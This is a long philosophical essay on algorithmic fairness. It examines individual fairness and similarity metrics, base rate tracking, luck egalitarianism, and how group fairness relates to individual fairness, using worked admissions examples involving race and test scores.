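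Waldron agrees with much of what Westen says about the word "equality", but thinks a deeper idea of equality can help people choose between standards. He discusses Iraq's missile attacks on Israel during the Gulf War. As he describes it, the Israeli government issued gas masks to citizens but not to people in the Occupied Territories, and said there were not enough for everyone. When there are too few masks, a demand for equal treatment is useless, because the only way to treat everyone equally is to give nobody a mask. Someone has to choose a principle for deciding who gets one.

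A government distributing masks for protection in an attack could give priority to citizens, to rescue workers, or to the people most at risk. Waldron argues that equal concern for everyone under the government's rule counts against putting citizens first, because that does nothing for non-citizens. Putting rescue workers first at least gives everyone a better chance of being rescued. Putting the most vulnerable first can bring their risk closer to other people's. In his example, people without a sealed room have a 50% chance of harm in an attack, compared with 10% for everyone else, and masks could lower their risk to near 10%. He admits that equal concern does not settle the choice between rescue workers and the most vulnerable.

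Equal concern could probably rule out some similarity metrics in the same way, such as one designed only to benefit the group that built it. But equal concern is a contested moral principle, so using it to choose a metric is still a moral choice. Binns makes a related point about computer scientists' use of the maxim. An applicant from one racial group can count as similar to an applicant from another only if the comparison leaves out race, and the maxim provides no reason to leave out race but keep test scores.

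### Fleisher's two universities

Fleisher uses the charge of emptiness to argue against individual fairness as a definition of fairness. He imagines two universities that each train a system on their own past admissions decisions. Both want students who will succeed. The first university defines success as graduating, earning good grades, taking part in activities that improve the university's reputation and finding a job afterwards.

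In the first case, Discriminatory Admissions, the committee had admitted white applicants at higher rates than Black applicants. The system learns this preference and favours white applicants even when their files are otherwise equivalent. Its predictions are also highly accurate, because racism at the university and in the job market makes it harder for Black students to succeed.

In the other case, Affirmative Action, the committee had added points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard American admissions test, because the test might be biased and because Black applicants typically have less access to test preparation. The system learns to admit more Black applicants.

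Fleisher expects even readers who doubt that affirmative action is permissible to agree that the first case is clearly worse. Yet both systems take race into account in a way that serves the university's goals, and each satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three people apply: a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400, a Black applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250. The discriminatory system gives them chances of admission of 80%, 50% and 35%, in that order. The affirmative action system gives them 70%, 85% and 70%. Three possible metrics all count a difference of 100 SAT points as a distance of 0.1 but handle race differently.

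| How the metric handles race | Discriminatory Admissions | Affirmative Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Fails | Fails |
| Adds 0.3 to the distance between a Black and a white applicant | Passes | Passes |
| Adds 150 points to Black applicants' scores before comparing | Fails | Passes |

A metric that ignores race puts the two applicants with 1400 at distance 0, but neither system gives them the same chance. A metric that adds 0.3 for a difference in race allows a gap of 30 percentage points between them, which is the gap in the discriminatory system. The metric that adds 150 points treats the white applicant with 1400 and the Black applicant with 1250 as identical. The affirmative action system gives both of them 70%, while the discriminatory system gives them 80% and 35%.

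Only the last metric separates the two cases the way Fleisher thinks it should. To choose it, someone must already have decided that it is fair to adjust for race in this way. A committed opponent of affirmative action would choose the metric that ignores race, and would also be making a moral judgement. Part of the disagreement between them may be factual, since evidence could show whether the SAT underestimates Black applicants. But in Discriminatory Admissions, it is not disputed that Black students succeed less often at the university. The question is whether the university may hold this against the next Black applicant.

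Fleisher's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The Lipschitz condition rules nothing out until someone supplies a metric.
2. A metric must specify which differences between people count, and by how much.
3. Any system, however discriminatory, satisfies the condition under some metric.
4. To reject the metrics that would excuse discrimination, one must judge which differences it is fair to count.
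5. The principle that similar people should receive similar treatment does not supply that judgement.

He concludes that the principle cannot be an informative definition of fairness, because nobody can apply it without already knowing a good deal about what is fair. At best it is a necessary condition, and necessary conditions can be uninformative. He points out that everyone who goes to college was born on Earth, but this is not much help in predicting who will get in.

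The first three steps follow from how the framework works, and few people would dispute the fifth. Anyone who wants to resist the argument will probably challenge the fourth step, by finding a way to choose the metric without judging what is fair.

One way to try to avoid a moral judgement is to fix in advance which features can never matter. Fleisher discusses a method by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun that requires a system to give the same result when only a protected attribute, such as race, changes. The method is simple, and Discriminatory Admissions would count as unfair under it. But so would Affirmative Action, because the method doesn't allow protected attributes to be used to correct for disadvantage. Allowing this was one of the attractions of Dwork and colleagues' approach. Deciding that race may never count is also as much a moral judgement as deciding that it sometimes may.

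### Letting prediction decide

Another approach, which looks purely technical, is to derive the similarity metric from data. Dwork and colleagues suggest that existing machine learning methods could partly automate the construction of a metric. Eva considers how this might work for an algorithm that predicts whether people will like the next James Bond film. A feature such as age would count towards similarity to the extent that it helps to predict who will like the film. Two people would then be similar if they were roughly the same in everything that predicts the outcome.

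Building the metric from predictive features may be harmless for a film. But in the university case, Discriminatory Admissions, race does help to predict success, so the metric would add distance between Black and white applicants, like the metric in the table that passed both systems. Eva himself notes that if a group has a higher rate of the predicted trait, the predictive features will usually include group membership or its proxies. The metric will then count members and non-members as different, so the Lipschitz condition may miss the discrimination.

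Eva's main objection is that this method needs a second algorithm. The first scores applicants, and the Lipschitz condition is supposed to check that it does so fairly. The second determines the metric by finding the predictive features, and someone now has to explain why that algorithm is fair.

An algorithm that produces the similarity metric may itself need to be fair. If it must satisfy the Lipschitz condition, it needs its own metric, which requires a third algorithm, and so on without end. If it must satisfy some other fairness requirement, Eva asks what that requirement is and why the Lipschitz condition should apply to one predictive algorithm but not the other. If it does not have to be fair at all, users must trust an unconstrained algorithm to produce a metric good enough to keep another algorithm fair.

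Eva may be too quick to call the middle option "convoluted and artificial". People often use one method to check a measuring instrument and another when they measure with it. A university could use group fairness requirements to check the algorithm that builds its metric, and then use the metric to compare individual applicants. It could also say that this algorithm only measures people and does not treat them in any way, so there is no reason to apply the Lipschitz condition to it. Neither reply removes the moral judgement, because the university would still have to choose the requirements for that algorithm, and those requirements would determine what counts as fair, which the metric was supposed to do.

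Eva has another objection that would apply even if every algorithm were perfectly fair. Several models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose a university tests two models that predict whether students will graduate. One relies mainly on test scores and the other on school grades, and each is right about 800 of 1,000 former students. Two new applicants have the same test score but very different grades. A metric based on the first model might put them 0.02 apart, and one based on the second might put them 0.4 apart. The university can't use accuracy to choose between the metrics, because the models are equally accurate.

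The university might require its system to satisfy the condition under both metrics, which amounts to using the smaller distance for each pair. This would protect the applicant with lower grades, but it would also stop the university from giving much weight to grades. Accuracy cannot settle whether that trade-off is acceptable either. Eva doubts that it would help to let applicants choose their own metric or to have experts choose one for them. The experts may be biased, and he thinks it "fanciful" to expect people to choose between equally accurate metrics in a principled and reliable way.

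When all the accurate models give two applicants similar chances of graduating, a university can treat the applicants as similar without choosing between the models. But someone still had to decide that the chance of graduating was the right thing to compare.

### Comparing groups by their base rates

Because of these objections, Eva prefers base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. This criterion treats two groups as similar to the extent that the predicted trait is equally common in both.

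Suppose a university predicts who will graduate. In group A, 60 of 100 students graduate, and in group B, 50 of 100 do. These base rates differ by 0.1, so the average scores should too, with A's higher. If the system gives A an average of 0.65 and B an average of 0.45, the gap is 0.2, twice the difference in base rates. The university can find this out from its records, without measuring the distance between any two students or asking anyone which students are alike.

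Eva's criterion forbids a gap between groups' scores that is larger or smaller than the gap between their base rates. The ban on larger gaps is the group counterpart of the Lipschitz condition. To illustrate the ban on smaller gaps, Eva considers a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If women reoffend much less often than men, he thinks it would be manifestly unfair to give both groups similar scores. The same idea for individuals would be an "inverse" Lipschitz condition, which requires people who differ to receive different treatment. That would restore the other half of Aristotle's complaint, about unequals who receive equal shares.

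Base rate tracking avoids both of Eva's objections, because it needs no second algorithm and does not depend on which features a model uses. But it still requires moral judgement, because someone has to choose how to compare the rates, which groups to compare, and which trait to predict.

The first choice is the least important, but it can still change the result. Eva allows that one might compare ratios instead of differences. In the example, A's base rate is 1.2 times B's. Average scores of 0.72 and 0.6 satisfy the ratio version, because their ratio is also 1.2, but fail the original version, because they differ by 0.12. Average scores of 0.3 and 0.2 satisfy the original version but fail the ratio version. This is Waldron's problem of the two scales again, and Eva does not say which version he prefers.

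The choice of groups matters more. Suppose that Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the students, and that half of each group graduates. The system gives Black women and white men an average score of 0.4, and Black men and white women an average of 0.6. Black and white students then both average 0.5, as do women and men, so the system satisfies base rate tracking in both comparisons. Only a comparison of the four smaller groups reveals that Black women score 0.2 lower than white women who are just as likely to graduate. Binns describes this general problem, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering, and notes that testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical.

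Using ever smaller groups does not solve the problem either. The smallest group is a single person, whose base rate is 1 if she graduates and 0 if she does not. Base rate tracking would then require the system to give every graduate a score exactly 1 higher than every dropout's, which only perfect prediction can achieve. Someone must therefore decide how small the groups should be. Eva refers to "protected" groups, and which groups deserve protection is a legal and ethical decision.

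Choosing which trait to predict raises the same problem as Discriminatory Admissions. Suppose that 80% of white students and 60% of Black students graduate, and that the gap is entirely due to racism at the university. Base rate tracking permits a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups' average scores. Its full form requires that gap, so a system that gave both groups the same average would fail. If the university instead predicted how well applicants would do at a university without racism, the base rates might be equal, and then the same gap would be unfair. But no records exist from such a university, and deciding to care about that trait is plainly a moral judgement.

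Eva is aware of this difficulty and replies that a fairness criterion for predictions should judge the predictions, not the history that produced the data or the decisions people make afterwards. A system might fairly give a disadvantaged group worse scores, and the university might then fairly compensate by giving the group's members preferential treatment. He adds that the Lipschitz condition would do no better if prediction fixed the metric. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the moral judgement to whoever turns the scores into decisions. If the university simply admits the applicants with the highest scores, perhaps nobody makes that judgement.

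Base rate tracking can also conflict with the other requirements that Eva would use alongside it. He and three colleagues have shown that, except in trivial cases, the full criterion is incompatible with equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates in both groups. A university that wanted to meet the criterion and also have equal error rates would have to decide which mattered more.

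Eva's criterion still has the advantage of simplicity. A university that uses it can publish a short list of groups and one predicted trait, which critics can then debate. A similarity metric contains a distance for every pair of applicants, and its moral assumptions may be spread through all of them. But the comparison is less one-sided than Eva suggests. He asks how the builders of a similarity metric can justify their choice of features, but he also has to justify his choice of groups and traits.

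### The metric as a summary of moral judgements

Supporters of individual fairness can admit that the moral judgements come first and argue that the metric is a useful way to combine them. This is a better reply than looking for a metric free of moral judgements. Fleisher, who sets out this reply on their behalf, calls it promising. It also fits what Dwork and colleagues wrote about a metric that society would agree on, an idea for which they cite John Rawls.

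Suppose an admissions committee agrees that family wealth should not count, that 100 SAT points should count as a distance of 0.1, and that an applicant who took the test in a second language should get some credit for it. Binns gives the last judgement as an example of what a metric can include, because a score achieved in a second language may indicate greater ability or effort. The committee has made three fairly simple judgements without looking at every pair of applicants, and it could not predict which pairs its admissions system will treat too differently. The metric extends these judgements to every pair, and the Lipschitz condition then identifies the pairs where the system departs from them.

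This might show the committee that its system gives lower scores to poorer applicants, though everyone had agreed to ignore wealth. It might also show that the members' own judgements are inconsistent. If they say that Ana and Ben are 0.05 apart, that Ben and Carla are 0.05 apart, and that Ana and Carla are 0.3 apart, no metric that obeys the triangle inequality can fit all three distances, since the first two allow Ana and Carla to be at most 0.1 apart. At least one of the judgements has to change, and the committee cannot determine which by arithmetic alone.

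Individual fairness can still be useful despite the circularity Fleisher complains of. A budget also presupposes decisions about what is worth paying for, and people still find it helpful to add up the figures. The practical value of the condition depends on how often organisations fail to act on moral views they already hold. This could happen quite often if a system has learned from decades of decisions that nobody has examined closely.

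Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. An anonymous referee suggested to Fleisher that supporters might defend the claim by appealing to reflective equilibrium, a method in which philosophers adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. If accepting individual fairness helps bring people's principles and judgements into line, they would be justified in believing it. Fleisher answers that this would not make it a definition, since most justified beliefs are not definitions.

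Supporters must also accept that a measure built for another purpose, such as the one from the AALIM cardiology project, will often be unsuitable, because Fleisher notes that it is unlikely to contain the necessary judgements about fairness. The metric can be no better than the judgements that go into it, so if the people who supply them are biased, it will apply their bias to every pair of people it compares. If some of the values involved cannot be traded off against each other, there may be no coherent metric to build.

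Finally, the reply gives no reason to accept the judgements themselves. If an opponent of affirmative action hears that the second university's system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the adjusted metric, he learns that the university has been consistent with its own view of fairness, but not why he should share that view.

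## How different moral views give different metrics

A supporter and an opponent of affirmative action would probably build different similarity metrics, and each could explain theirs. They are likely to disagree about where the differences between applicants come from and which of those differences it is fair to hold against someone, and both kinds of belief affect how far apart a metric places two applicants.

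### From a theory of justice to a distance

Binns uses luck egalitarianism to show how a moral theory can supply a metric. Luck egalitarians believe it is unjust for people to be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. They see no injustice when someone is worse off because of a free choice whose results she could foresee, or an informed risk that turned out badly.

A luck egalitarian who builds an admissions metric would therefore ask how far applicants are responsible for each feature in their files. Binns cites a proposal by Hoda Heidari and colleagues to divide features into "circumstance" and "effort". Having parents who can pay for test tutoring is a circumstance, so it should not improve anyone's chances. Even if the metric leaves out tutoring, its effects remain in the test score. If tutoring adds 40 points on average, a luck egalitarian would subtract 40 from tutored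 applicants' scores before comparing them, which puts a tutored applicant with 1440 at distance 0 from an untutored applicant with 1400.

Luck egalitarians disagree about natural talent. If talent is a matter of luck, the metric should correct for it too, and perhaps compare only effort. If people may benefit from their talents, the metric can use the score once the builders have removed the effect of tuition. Binns also mentions critics who think that some freely chosen disadvantages deserve compensation, such as those of someone who gives up a lucrative career to help others. These critics might adjust the grades of an applicant who chose to nurse a sick parent, which a strict luck egalitarian would not do. Other critics doubt that any feature is free from the influence of oppressive structures. If they are right, there may be no pure measure of effort to compare.

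The main alternative is to take qualifications at face value, so that two applicants with the same score count as alike however they got it. Binns calls this a "raw" similarity metric and associates it with the belief that differences in scores result from personal choices. One could also argue that a university should pick the students who are best prepared now, whatever the reason. Either way, the metric rests on the moral view that points gained through tuition should count as much as any others.

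### What matters and what can be measured

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the "construct space") from the measurements it has (the "observed space"). A university might care about grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but have only applicants' descriptions of themselves in a questionnaire. An employer might care about knowledge of the job but know only how many years of experience each applicant has.

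Friedler and colleagues define individual fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the qualities that matter. The system can only use measurements, so showing that its decisions are fair requires an assumption about how those measurements relate to the qualities. The researchers describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews.

Under "what you see is what you get", the distance between two people's measurements is almost the same as the distance between their real qualities, with an error of perhaps 0.01. In admissions, this means some combination of grades and test scores correctly reflects how applicants differ in true ability. A system that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the measurements also satisfies it on the qualities, to within 0.01.

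Under "we're all equal", social groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities that matter, so the Earthmover distance between them is close to zero. Individuals may still differ a great deal. If the groups' measurements are far apart, the measuring process must have separated them. Friedler and colleagues call this structural bias, and cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American test-takers. They proved that if the groups really are equal, a system that gives them equal outcomes does not discriminate, meaning that it does not push the groups apart relative to their real qualities.

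Both worldviews can be false at once, because a biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference. Suppose group B is ahead of group A by an average of 40 points in true ability but by 100 points on the test. Using the raw scores rates A's members 60 points too low relative to B's. Adding 100 points to their scores overcorrects by 40, and Friedler and colleagues would count the resulting decisions as discrimination against B. Binns also mentions the possibility that the group that looks less qualified is actually more qualified, in which case even 100 points would be too few.

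### Which beliefs are empirical and which are moral

"What you see is what you get" is an empirical claim about measurement. "We're all equal" is also empirical if it means that groups do not differ in the relevant qualities. Both are hard to test. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime. The group's recorded rate of reoffending will be too high, but the true rate is typically impossible to measure, so anyone judging the system has to make an assumption. Evidence can still make an assumption more or less plausible, as the research on SAT questions does.

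Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from something outside people's control, such as a bad neighbourhood school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. However, a study showing that the groups differ in ability would refute the empirical reading, while someone who holds the moral reading could accept the study and still treat the groups as equal.

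The choice of qualities is a moral matter too. Friedler and colleagues describe an admissions office that could look for ability at the time of application, potential at birth, or the ability applicants would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. An accurate test of present ability might suit the first aim but be misleading for the others. They cite the economist John Roemer, who suggests that such disagreements are about when in a person's life opportunities should be made equal, after which people are responsible for their own choices and effort.

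Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, make the division clearer by adding a third stage. People are born with some potential, develop it into abilities, then have those abilities measured. Hertweck and colleagues use "life's bias" for differences between groups that arise as potential develops into abilities, and "measurement bias" for those that arise when abilities are measured.

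They illustrate this with Binns's example of a bank whose records show that women repay loans less often than men. One possible cause is that clerks gave men more time to pay. This is measurement bias, since women who are just as good at repaying end up with worse records. Another is that women are more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. This is life's bias, and the records are accurate. Correcting for the clerks' leniency would improve the bank's predictions, but correcting for single parenthood could make them worse, so the bank needs a moral reason to make that second correction.

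People disagree about whether life's bias is always unjust. A luck egalitarian objects to any part of it that does not come from people's own choices. Hertweck and colleagues contrast this with Rawls, who accepts inequalities that reflect talent and motivation if social class at birth does not influence them and the worst-off benefit as much as possible. Some philosophers also think parents do nobody an injustice by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures than in others.

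These views can lead to different metrics even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose group A's average test score is 100 points below group B's, and researchers attribute 30 points of the gap to biased questions, 50 to worse schools and 20 to A's members spending less time preparing.

| View of the university's task | Points added to group A's scores |
|---|---|
| Compare test results as they stand | 0 |
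| Compare present ability | 30 |
| Also correct for unequal schools | 80 |
| Correct for every difference between the groups | 100 |

A luck egalitarian might stop at 80 points, because the last 20 seem to result from choices. Hertweck and colleagues give a reason to go further. They argue that if two groups have the same potential at birth, one is unlikely to contain more people who make worse choices just by chance, so something outside individuals' control has probably influenced those choices.

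A flat adjustment for each group is a crude way to apply luck egalitarianism. It gives 80 points to a member of A who attended an excellent school and nothing to a member of B who attended a terrible one. Adjusting for the school itself would fit the theory better where the university has the data. Binns presents the group adjustment only as a rough consensus about how disadvantaged a group is.

### The 100-point example

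In Binns's version, an admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers group A applicants' SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The panel therefore treats an A applicant with 1500 as similar to a B applicant with 1600. This decision determines which systems count as fair.

Let the raw metric be the gap between two scores divided by 400, so applicants 100 points apart are at a distance of 0.25. The adjusted metric adds 100 points to the score of every applicant in group A and does the same calculation. One classifier uses raw scores and gives a 0.6 chance of admission at 1500 and 0.8 at 1600. Another applies the same rule to the adjusted scores.

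| Applicant | Chance from raw scores | Chance from adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 1500 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Group B, 1500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Group B, 1600 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The raw-score classifier satisfies the raw metric because the chances of applicants with 1500 and 1600 differ by 0.2, and the metric allows them to differ by up to 0.25. It fails the adjusted metric, which puts the A applicant with 1500 and the B applicant with 1600 at distance 0, because their chances still differ by 0.2.

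The adjusted-score classifier gives those two applicants the same chance, so it passes the adjusted metric. It fails the raw metric because the two applicants with 1500 are at distance 0 but have different chances, 0.8 for the A applicant and 0.6 for the B applicant.

A more lenient scale would not help in either case, since any multiple of 0 is 0. The university also can't easily satisfy both metrics. The raw metric requires that an A applicant and a B applicant who both have 1500 get the same chance. The adjusted metric requires that the A applicant with 1500 and a B applicant with 1600 get the same chance. Together they require that B applicants with 1500 and 1600 get the same chance, and the same argument applies to any two scores 100 points apart. If a higher score never lowers anyone's chance, a classifier can satisfy both metrics only by giving everybody the same chance.

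Someone can therefore object to either classifier. Under the adjusted-score classifier, the B applicant with 1500 can object that an A applicant with the same score has a better chance. Under the raw-score classifier, the A applicant with 1500 can object that she overcame more to get her score than the B applicant did to get 1600. Both applicants can appeal to individual fairness, but it does not settle the matter, just as it did not for Fleisher's two universities.

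### Two routes to "fair affirmative action"

Dwork and colleagues proposed two ways to reach statistical parity between groups that are far apart under the metric while staying as fair as possible to individuals.

One option is to adjust the metric. Dwork and colleagues connect this with a common argument for affirmative action, that the original metric misses potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other group, rather than the people with the same test scores. The metric's builders keep distances within each group roughly the same and change the distances between members of different groups. Formally, they look for the metric closest to the old one among those that make the Earthmover distance between the groups small. By the Earthmover theorem, any classifier that satisfies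 the condition under the new metric will accept the groups at nearly equal rates.

Adding 100 points to A's scores does this exactly if the two groups' score distributions are identical except that A's is 100 points lower. After the adjustment, the distributions coincide, so the Earthmover distance between them is zero.

The other route is the matching method from the lender example. It drops the Lipschitz condition between the groups and gives each member of the disadvantaged group a chance equal to the average among her matches in the other group.

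Suppose every A applicant has a score of 1500, while half of the B applicants have 1500 and half have 1600. The B applicants receive chances of 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. Each A applicant is matched half with B applicants at 1500 and half with those at 1600, and so receives a chance of 0.7. Both groups now have an average chance of 0.7, but an A applicant has a better chance than a B applicant with the same score. Dwork and colleagues proved that such breaches of individual fairness are limited on average by the average distance of the matches. Here the largest breach is 0.1 and the average distance is 0.125.

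Dwork and colleagues recommend this route particularly when distances between groups are less reliable than distances within them. A lender might know how to compare two immigrants or two natives, but not an immigrant with a native. The lender's loss function normally takes both groups into account, but they suggest removing its influence over the disadvantaged group if the decision-maker knows too little about that group, or if the group has a special legal status because of past discrimination.

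Matching people to others nearby is also meant to stop a hostile decision-maker from reaching parity by choosing the group's weakest members, but this protection can fail. For example, if A applicants score 1400 or 1500 and B applicants score 1500 or 1600, with equal numbers at each score in each group, every possible matching has the same average distance. The method may then match the stronger A applicants mostly with the weaker B applicants. If B applicants with 1500 have a 0.6 chance of acceptance and those with 1600 have a 0.8 chance, A applicants with 1400 could get a higher chance (0.725) than those with 1500 (0.675).

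The two routes can lead to similar decisions with different justifications. If a university adjusts the metric, it tells a rejected B applicant that the successful A applicant with the same score was really stronger. If it relaxes the condition instead, it admits that the two were alike by its metric but says that equal rates mattered more.

### Is the conflict only apparent?

Many papers present individual and group fairness as goals that a designer has to trade off against each other. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, conclude that group fairness may unavoidably damage individual fairness. They discuss a system that uses different cut-offs for different groups, so that two defendants with the same risk score can receive different classifications.

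Binns thinks the conflict is really between unstated assumptions. If disparities come from unjust structures, he argues, one can express this with either statistical parity or a metric adjusted for group membership. If they come from personal choices, one can use either a raw metric or equal calibration, which requires risk scores to be equally accurate guides to outcomes in each group. The raw metric conflicts with statistical parity, but the adjusted metric conflicts with equal calibration in much the same way, and in that case the individual requirement is the one that corrects for injustice.

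In the example from Wu and colleagues, treating the two defendants differently is unfair to individuals only if having the same score means they are alike. If heavier policing has inflated one group's scores, the two defendants are not alike.

Friedler and colleagues argued that individual fairness mechanisms work under the worldview "what you see is what you get" and group mechanisms under "we're all equal". But they define an individual fairness mechanism as one that preserves distances between measurements, which amounts to assuming an unadjusted metric. If the builders may adjust the distances, as Dwork and colleagues always allowed, individual fairness is no longer tied to "what you see is what you get".

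A mathematical result might seem to show that group and individual fairness really do conflict. In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) studied how to make a system's predictions satisfy statistical parity with as little loss of accuracy as possible. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the best correction always violates the Lipschitz condition unless the predictions already satisfied parity, even if the distance is multiplied by a constant. The same is true of every nontrivial optimal compromise between accuracy and parity.

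The proof concerns a metric that compares people's qualifications and ignores their group. Like the adjusted-score classifier in the 100-point example, the best correction gives different results to people from different groups who are at distance 0. Binns can accept the theorem, because he agrees that parity conflicts with a raw metric. Xu and Strohmer also found that parity can be compatible with a looser rule, which only requires that people within a certain distance be treated within a certain margin of each other. For example, the adjusted-score classifier would satisfy a rule that applicants less than 20 points apart must have chances within 0.25 of each other, since their chances differ by at most just under 0.24.

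Hertweck and colleagues raise a more serious problem for Binns. They argue that the cause of a disparity does not determine whether parity is the right response. In one of their cases, discrimination forces mothers from a "green" group to live near polluting factories, so their children are more likely to have a severe congenital disorder. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows which fetuses need it. The disparity is plainly unjust, but parity would be a mistake because it would mean giving the therapy to some who are healthy or withholding it from some who are ill, with no benefit to anyone.

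In their other case, rescue drones respond to a flood. Most of the "orange" group live in a crowded city and most of the "green" group in suburbs, where a drone is less likely to find anyone to save. Sending the drones where they will probably save the most lives might give orange residents ten times the green residents' chance of rescue. Where people live is not the result of injustice here, but Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness calls for more equal chances, because everyone equally deserves to be saved. They admit that this example is less secure, and that the number of lives saved should count too.

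These cases show that the choice of a fairness requirement depends on what the decision distributes and who needs it, as well as on whether a disparity is unjust. But the cases do not restore the conflict between individual and group fairness. A metric based on medical need gives the right answer about the therapy, and so does equal calibration. A metric that puts all flood victims at distance 0 requires equal chances of rescue, as parity does. Binns already lists the purpose of the decision among the questions that any designer has to answer, and he could add it to the assumptions that people should state.

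*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) goes too far when it concludes from Binns's argument that individual and group fairness "are actually the same". Even if a university and its critics agreed that group A deserves 100 extra points, statistical parity would let the university choose among group A's applicants by lottery, while a metric with the 100 points added would not.

The adjusted metric does not guarantee parity. If half of A's adjusted scores are 1400 and half are 1600, while all of B's are 1500, the averages are equal. A classifier that gives a 25% chance at 1600 and none at 1500 or below satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but it admits 12.5% of A and nobody from B. Binns accepts that the two kinds of requirement differ in implementation, but the difference goes further, because people who share all his assumptions about disadvantage would still have to decide whether they owe something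 to each applicant, to the groups as wholes, or to both.

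## Values that may not fit on one scale

Even if a university and its critics agreed on why groups' scores differ, what the university owes each applicant, and which values should guide admissions, they would still have to turn those values into a number for every pair of applicants. Fleisher argues that for many tasks nobody can do this accurately, because some moral values are incommensurable.

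### Insensitivity to sweetening

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure, so that nobody can trade one against the other predictably. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the idea to the Pythagoreans, who hoped to explain everything with whole numbers and their ratios, but found that no such ratio relates the side of a square to its diagonal. They also quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's test, which counts two options as incommensurable if neither is better and there could be a third that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

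The third option is often one of the first two with a small improvement. In one of Fleisher's examples, Adele has finished her doctorate and cannot choose between working for a charity and becoming an assistant professor. A friend offers her $20 to take the professorship. If the two jobs were exactly equally good, the $20 would decide her choice, but Adele could reasonably remain undecided. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening.

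Fleisher applies the idea to individual fairness in an example called Hard Admissions Choice. Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, while Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both intellectual achievement and a nurturing community, and it is undecided after its first meeting. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee agrees that this improves her application but still cannot choose between her and Bridget.

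Fleisher adds an ideal applicant, Alice, so that an applicant's distance from Alice measures how far she falls short. He then derives three statements:

1. The committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire with 1300, so they are equally far from Alice.
2. It cannot choose between Bridget and Claire with 1320, so they are also equally far from Alice.
3. Claire's application is better with 1320, so it is closer to Alice than her application with 1300.

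The first two statements imply that both versions of Claire are the same distance from Alice, but the third contradicts this. No three numbers can satisfy all three statements, and Fleisher concludes that no similarity metric can represent the committee's values.

### Does the contradiction follow?

The first two statements assume that if the committee cannot choose between two applicants, the two are equally far from the ideal. Adele's case was supposed to show that this kind of inference fails, since her indecision did not make the two jobs equally good. A committee could likewise be undecided between two applicants at different distances from Alice.

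Fleisher's argument works better as a claim about rankings. Of any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. So if distance from Alice had to record the committee's whole ranking, two people would have to be equally far from her whenever the committee had no preference between them. The contradiction then proves that no set of numbers can record this ranking. Rabinowicz makes the same general point in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, that we cannot give each incommensurable item a number for its place in the order of value.

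A similarity metric only limits how differently people can be treated, so it does not have to rank them. The following distances are consistent with one another and obey the triangle inequality.

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Claire with 1300 and Claire with 1320 | 0.02 |
| Bridget and Claire, with either score | 0.30 |
| Alice and Claire with 1320 | 0.40 |
| Alice and Bridget | 0.41 |
| Alice and Claire with 1300 | 0.42 |

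Under this metric, the university may raise Claire's chance of admission by up to two percentage points for her better score. It can do this without deciding whether she is a stronger applicant than Bridget. Bridget is slightly closer to Alice than Claire was at first, but this does not make Bridget the better applicant, because Bridget and Claire fall short of Alice in different ways.

It is harder to justify setting the distance between Bridget and Claire at 0.30. The committee may be unable to say whether they differ more than two applicants whose files are identical except for test scores of 1300 and 1400. Raising the second score to 1420 may not help, even though a 120-point gap is clearly larger than a 100-point gap. This is insensitivity to sweetening again, but about who is similar rather than who is better. Under any metric, the distance between Bridget and Claire must be larger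 than, smaller than or equal to each of the other two distances, so choosing a metric settles comparisons that the committee could not make.

This supports a weaker conclusion than Fleisher's. Many metrics exist for the Hard Admissions Choice, but the committee's values do not determine which one to use. That is still a serious problem, because giving Claire a 75% chance of admission and Bridget a 50% chance is fair if the distance between them is 0.30 and unfair if it is 0.20.

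### Working without an exact distance

The committee might decide that applicants it cannot choose between should be at distance 0. Bridget would then have the same chance as Claire whether Claire scored 1300 or 1320, so Claire's chance would be the same at both scores. If the committee would have stayed undecided until Claire reached 1360, gaining the first 50 points would not help her either.

A cautious committee could use the smallest distance that any member would defend, perhaps 0.10. Like satisfying the metrics of two equally accurate models at once, this leaves little room for differences that may be real. The largest defensible distance, perhaps 0.40, leaves too much room for unequal treatment. If most of the volunteers were women, a biased university could give volunteers much worse chances and stay within the limit.

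The committee could also keep the whole range from 0.10 to 0.40. A gap of up to 10 percentage points would then be fair, a gap of more than 40 would be unfair, and anything in between would get no verdict. This is probably the most honest answer, but it would not help an applicant who complained about a gap of 25 points.

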